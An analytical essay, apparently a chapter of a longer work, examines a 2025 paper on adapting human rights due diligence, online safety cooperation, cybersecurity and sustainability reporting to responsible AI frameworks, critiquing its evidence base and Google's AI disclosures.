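Jana's fullest statement on AI governance is a paper she wrote with four other people for a conference on AI ethics. *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) defines "frameworks" as the principles, standards, guidelines and laws that aim to make AI development and use responsible. Examples range from the EU AI Act to the principles of individual companies, including Google. Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues argue that much of the work these frameworks call for is not new, since companies have spent decades assessing harm to people, moderating online content, defending networks and reporting on their environmental record. They say writers of AI rules should adapt the methods developed in those fields before inventing their own.

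Jana is third of the paper's five authors, who do not say who wrote which part, so nobody can attribute a particular sentence to her. Guessing from the style would mislead. For instance, the authors want companies to publish "numbers and narrative" together, which sounds like advice from a former business journalist. But the first author, Dunstan Allison-Hope, had already proposed in *25 Insights, 25 Years* (2024) that companies pair their performance indicators with an account of the context. At least six of the 2025 paper's ten insights have clear forerunners in that essay.

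Allison-Hope spent five years on the sustainability team at BT, the British telecoms company, and 20 years at BSR, the organisation that Google's reviewers consulted about Dynamic World. The essay mentions more than 120 human rights assessments, mostly for technology companies, including Google. Allison-Hope is now an independent consultant, an adviser at Sancroft and a board member of the Christchurch Call Foundation, which works against terrorist content online, according to Sancroft's *Dunstan Allison-Hope*.

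Angela McKay joined Microsoft in 2008 and led its public policy work on cybersecurity, according to ITIF's *Angela McKay*. Tapestry Networks' *Angela McKay* lists her as a Google director whose team tries to anticipate and prevent emerging threats. According to a footnote in the paper, she contributed "while at Google", which implies that she has since left. Her present post is unknown. The other two authors are Woodruff and Kelley, Jana's co-authors on the school lesson.

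### Human rights as a checklist

The paper's first proposal is to use international human rights treaties as a list of what can go wrong. The treaties cover privacy, free expression, health, education and fair working conditions, among other things. A reviewer who works through all of them is less likely to miss a harm than one who starts from scratch or from a recent scandal. Courts and UN committees have also spent decades working out what each right means in practice.

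Governments wrote these treaties for governments, so companies need a second document to apply them. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) cover the state's duty to protect human rights, the company's responsibility to respect them, and victims' access to remedy. Allison-Hope and colleagues follow the Guiding Principles in judging a risk's severity by its scope (how many people it affects), its scale (how grave the harm is) and its remediability (whether anyone can put it right). If a chatbot gives a million people the wrong opening hours for a museum, the scope is wide, but the harm is slight and easy to correct. If software leads police to arrest the wrong man, it may harm only him and his family, but the harm is grave and he cannot get the lost time back. Google's 2022 risk formula had no separate term for whether a harm could be undone.

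A shared list should also reduce duplication. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online services, requires companies to assess risks to fundamental rights and, separately, risks to civic discourse and public health. The authors consider the second set redundant because the rights to vote and to health already cover it. Participants at a 2026 meeting discussed a related concern about free speech, that regulating by risk instead of by rights can lead to the removal of lawful content, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Rights and Risks Forum Event Report* (2026).

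The authors also criticise the EU AI Act and NIST's 2023 framework for not referring to the Guiding Principles or to the similar guidelines of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They prefer the OECD's own AI principles, which have cited its standards for business conduct since a revision in May 2024. The OECD has since published guidance on applying both the standards and the principles to AI, which Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* dates to 19 February 2026. This is close to what the authors had asked for, but the early reception was mixed. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch called the guidance useful but was disappointed that the final text did not identify the many risks AI poses to people and the environment. A framework can therefore borrow the procedure without the checklist that is supposed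 to prevent omissions.

Even with a complete list, some decisions remain open. In the 2024 essay, Allison-Hope wrote that human rights define how a company should do business but do not always determine what business it should do. One example was whether to release generative AI models openly. Open release lets more researchers find faults but also gives bad actors easier access, and specialists who agree on both points still disagree about whether to do it. Google's reviewers faced a similar choice over Dynamic World. The joint paper contains only a milder version of this point, that the right safeguard may vary by place and context.

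### Risks that no company can fix alone

The next argument comes from online safety. People who sexually exploit children move between social media and private messaging, and violent extremists also spread their activity over several services, so each company sees only part of it. Companies responded by sharing warning signs through joint bodies such as the Tech Coalition and the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. Allison-Hope and colleagues expect AI to need similar cooperation, particularly between the company that develops a model and the company that deploys it. They mention financial services but do not develop the example.

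Suppose a bank uses another firm's model to screen loan applications. After a year, the bank finds that the model has rejected 30% of self-employed applicants and 15% of employees with similar incomes and repayment records. The bank can detect this gap because it has the applications, decisions and later repayments, but it does not know that very few of the loan records in the training data came from self-employed people. The developer knows that, but does not know who applies to this bank, where the bank has set the cut-off or how often its staff overrule the model.

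If the bank also adjusted the model using its own past decisions, neither company can find the cause alone. The bank would have to share its rejection rates, and the developer the make-up of its training data. If a second bank's figures showed the same gap, the fault would more likely lie in the model than in either bank's adjustments.

In 2024, Allison-Hope had suggested that work on business uses of technology should be split about evenly between developers and deployers, whereas the field seemed to give 90% of its effort to developers and 10% to deployers. These figures are an impression from experience. An even split would also favour companies like Google, since it would move scrutiny from the developer to its customers. The point is still correct in the bank's case, because the developer could not have discovered the 30% figure by testing its own model more carefully.

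### Continuous assessment and disclosure

A formal risk assessment takes a long time and soon goes out of date. Allison-Hope had watched companies diligently check their progress against old recommendations, many of which no longer made sense because the technology or the politics had changed. The joint paper therefore recommends that companies keep an up-to-date register of their main risks, review their safeguards regularly, talk with outsiders, and run a complaints process, which can also reveal new kinds of harm. For risks that involve an adversary, the paper draws on cybersecurity, where teams follow threats in real time and rehearse their response to an attack. It adds that the same feature can be both a danger and a safeguard. A recommender system may spread harmful posts, but the company can also use it to promote better ones instead of deleting anything.

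On disclosure, the authors compare more than 100 years of financial reporting and more than 20 years of sustainability reporting with "less than five years" of reporting on responsible AI. The last figure is too low for Google, which published its first progress report in 2019, six years before the paper. The authors want companies to publish figures that readers can compare over time and across companies. They also want an explanation beside each figure, because a number such as the volume of content removed does not alone show whether a company did well. They suggest organizing reports under the four headings used in climate reporting: governance, strategy, risk, and metrics and targets.

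Two figures from Google's mid-2022 update, both given without a base number, are a good test of this standard. Google reported that its fairness consultations, in which people from different backgrounds test a product for unfair behaviour, had increased by 100% in a year. It also reported a 68% rise in reviews that led to a model card or data card, which describes what a model or dataset contains and how it should be used.

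The figures fail on comparability because a 100% increase could mean a rise from 5 consultations to 10 or from 500 to 1,000, and a reader in 2023 could not have continued the series. They also provide little context. If Google held 100 reviews in the first year and 50 led to cards, then held 200 in the second year and 84 led to cards, the number leading to cards would have risen by 68%, but the share would have fallen from 50% to 42%. It is unclear whether a rise or a fall would be good, since more cards could mean that reviewers had become stricter or that more teams were arriving without proper documentation.

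Google did offer some narrative, explaining that reviewers often made fairness testing a condition of approval, which may account for part of the first increase. The update appeared three years before the paper, so Google could not have followed the paper's advice when writing it. But financial reports routinely gave a base number long before 2022. The switch to NIST's headings in 2025 made Google's reports easier to compare with other companies' reports but harder to compare with its own earlier ones.

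### Consultation and the limits of law

Allison-Hope and colleagues think it is much easier to promise consultation than to do it well. AI can affect almost anyone, so a company has to reach many places and communities, and it needs staff who can negotiate, resolve conflicts and listen. The people affected may know little about data science and have much less power than the company. The authors compare them with people living with polluted air, whose priorities can differ from those of the experts who write environmental law. The authors want companies to prioritize those most at risk, especially outside the United States and the EU, and to use surveys as well as meetings.

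They nevertheless oppose regulating consultation too closely, for several reasons. Companies already talk to outsiders to run their business, for example through user research, and a separate consultation required by law might have little connection with real decisions. People speak less freely when they know that others will record the conversation and scrutinize it for years. Outsiders also have limited time. The places that regulate consultation are mostly not those where AI may do the most harm, so a company could focus on satisfying EU regulators and neglect people elsewhere.

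These reasons are sensible, but the conclusion also suits companies. The paper proposes that private consultations should count as evidence of compliance, with anonymised summaries in place of a full record. The company would normally write the summary, so a regulator would find it hard to tell whether it had ignored the most critical participants. The paper partly addresses this by asking companies to be more open about how they use what they hear. It also recommends adding public consultations, like those of the Global Network Initiative, a body for companies and civil society groups that Allison-Hope helped to create. Allison-Hope joined it as an independent expert in April 2024, according to its *GNI Welcomes New Member* (2024). An independent reader with access to the confidential notes would be a stronger check, much as auditors see accounts that the public does not.

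Similarly, the authors think law in general should mostly set broad aims and require processes such as risk assessment, because laws are hard to amend and governments drafted both the Digital Services Act and the EU AI Act before generative AI became prominent. They would put detailed rules mainly in voluntary industry standards, such as the technical standard for recording where a picture or video came from. They allow exceptions, including outright bans on some uses. The argument about speed is strong, but the authors do not explain what should happen when companies decline to follow a voluntary standard.

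### Getting to no

The authors want companies to abandon a culture in which every review ends in a launch. They say the process should also allow "getting to no", so that reviewers can reject a product or have the team rethink it from the beginning. Google's AI Principles reviews could already end this way, as the 2019 credit-scoring decision shows. The authors also ask companies to describe the results of these reviews in their public reports, in enough detail for investors and others to use. Google's 2025 and 2026 progress reports do not meet that standard because they omit the company's reasons for turning projects down.

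However, the authors also argue that withholding an AI system may achieve little if a competitor releases a similar one, just as selling a coal mine to another company does not reduce emissions. In 2024, Allison-Hope asked what good it did to talk a large company out of a sale that a small one then made with less oversight. A product manager could use this argument against any refusal, but it holds only if the competitor's product is as capable and arrives about as soon. The authors write only that restraint "doesn't necessarily" lead to better outcomes, and they do not say how a reviewer should weigh this argument against the opposing one.

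The last insight is that, under the UN Guiding Principles, a company may not use the good it does in one place to offset harm in another. Suppose the bank's model approves 500 reliable borrowers whom the old method would have refused, but wrongly refuses 100 others. The authors accept that large benefits can support a decision to go ahead. But those approvals do not cancel the bank's duty to the 100 people it wrongly refused, who still need a way to appeal and a model that makes fewer such mistakes.

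They also think the rule has led companies to separate the staff who look for benefits from the staff who look for risks. Projects "for good" then go ahead without anyone trained to spot harm, and risk specialists arrive after the main decisions. They would have both groups work together from the start. Allison-Hope's earlier essay proposed a bolder remedy, adding a fourth part to the Guiding Principles on promoting human rights, which the joint paper does not take up.

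### The repetition test

Allison-Hope and colleagues chose their ten insights by what they call a "repetition test". An insight passes if experts with long practical experience find themselves repeating it when they give advice. The experts are the authors, who cite thousands of hours of work on responsible AI. They compare the test to saturation in interview research, the point at which further interviews produce no new themes. Researchers who claim saturation can normally say how many people they interviewed and how they sorted the answers, but the authors report no sample, count or outside check on their selection.

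Repetition is also hard to interpret. Experts repeat advice because it works, but also because clients keep ignoring it or because their profession sells it. Allison-Hope had published many of these points in a 2024 essay written from experience, without research or interviews, so they were bound to pass the test. Passing is reasonable evidence that practitioners find the advice usable, but poor evidence that it reduces harm, and the paper contains no measured case of a borrowed method reducing harm.

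Four of the five authors did the work while at Google, and Google paid for the fifth author's part. Some of the recommendations, such as fewer overlapping rules and looser requirements for consultation, would clearly help a company like Google. Others, including fuller disclosure and more refusals, would cost it money or embarrass it. The paper therefore does not read as simple lobbying, though the recommendations that would help Google call for more caution than the others. The authors call their approach "necessarily aspirational" and say they are not describing how any company acts today, so the paper is not evidence of what Google does.

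### Severe risks from advanced AI

The paper contains very little about the most severe risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or that escapes its developer's control. The authors cite the Bletchley Declaration, a statement by governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and name the Frontier Model Forum as advancing safety research. The Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists biology, cyber and security among the Forum's workstreams. But the authors do not discuss the policies that leading developers have written for such dangers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve of these, including one from Google DeepMind. In 2024, Allison-Hope stated a preference for concentrating on near-term harms, arguing that this would also prepare people for later ones, and the omission fits that view.

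*AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in April 2025, argued that borrowed methods can help with severe risks too. It identified four traits that no other single field combines: AI risk changes quickly, usually involves an adversary, takes many forms and falls on society instead of on the company that caused it. Each trait has a parallel in some other field. Banks put one person in charge of each type of risk and have these people meet regularly, which suits fast-changing risks. Cybersecurity specialists analyse the attacker and the defences separately. Large companies have both internal and external auditors, and environmental assessors combine very different kinds of harm and evidence.

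These are good ideas for organising the work, and a developer could adopt most of them without waiting for a law. They are less helpful for estimating risk. A pandemic started with an engineered virus would rank at the top for scope, scale and remediability, but that doesn't show whether a particular model makes one more likely. Banks and security teams have long records of losses and attacks to draw on, but no such record exists for AI-assisted pandemics, so developers have to test directly what a model can do. AI Frontiers complained that AI companies merely give risk assessment new names, such as "evaluations", but testing whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen provides evidence that methods from the older fields could not.
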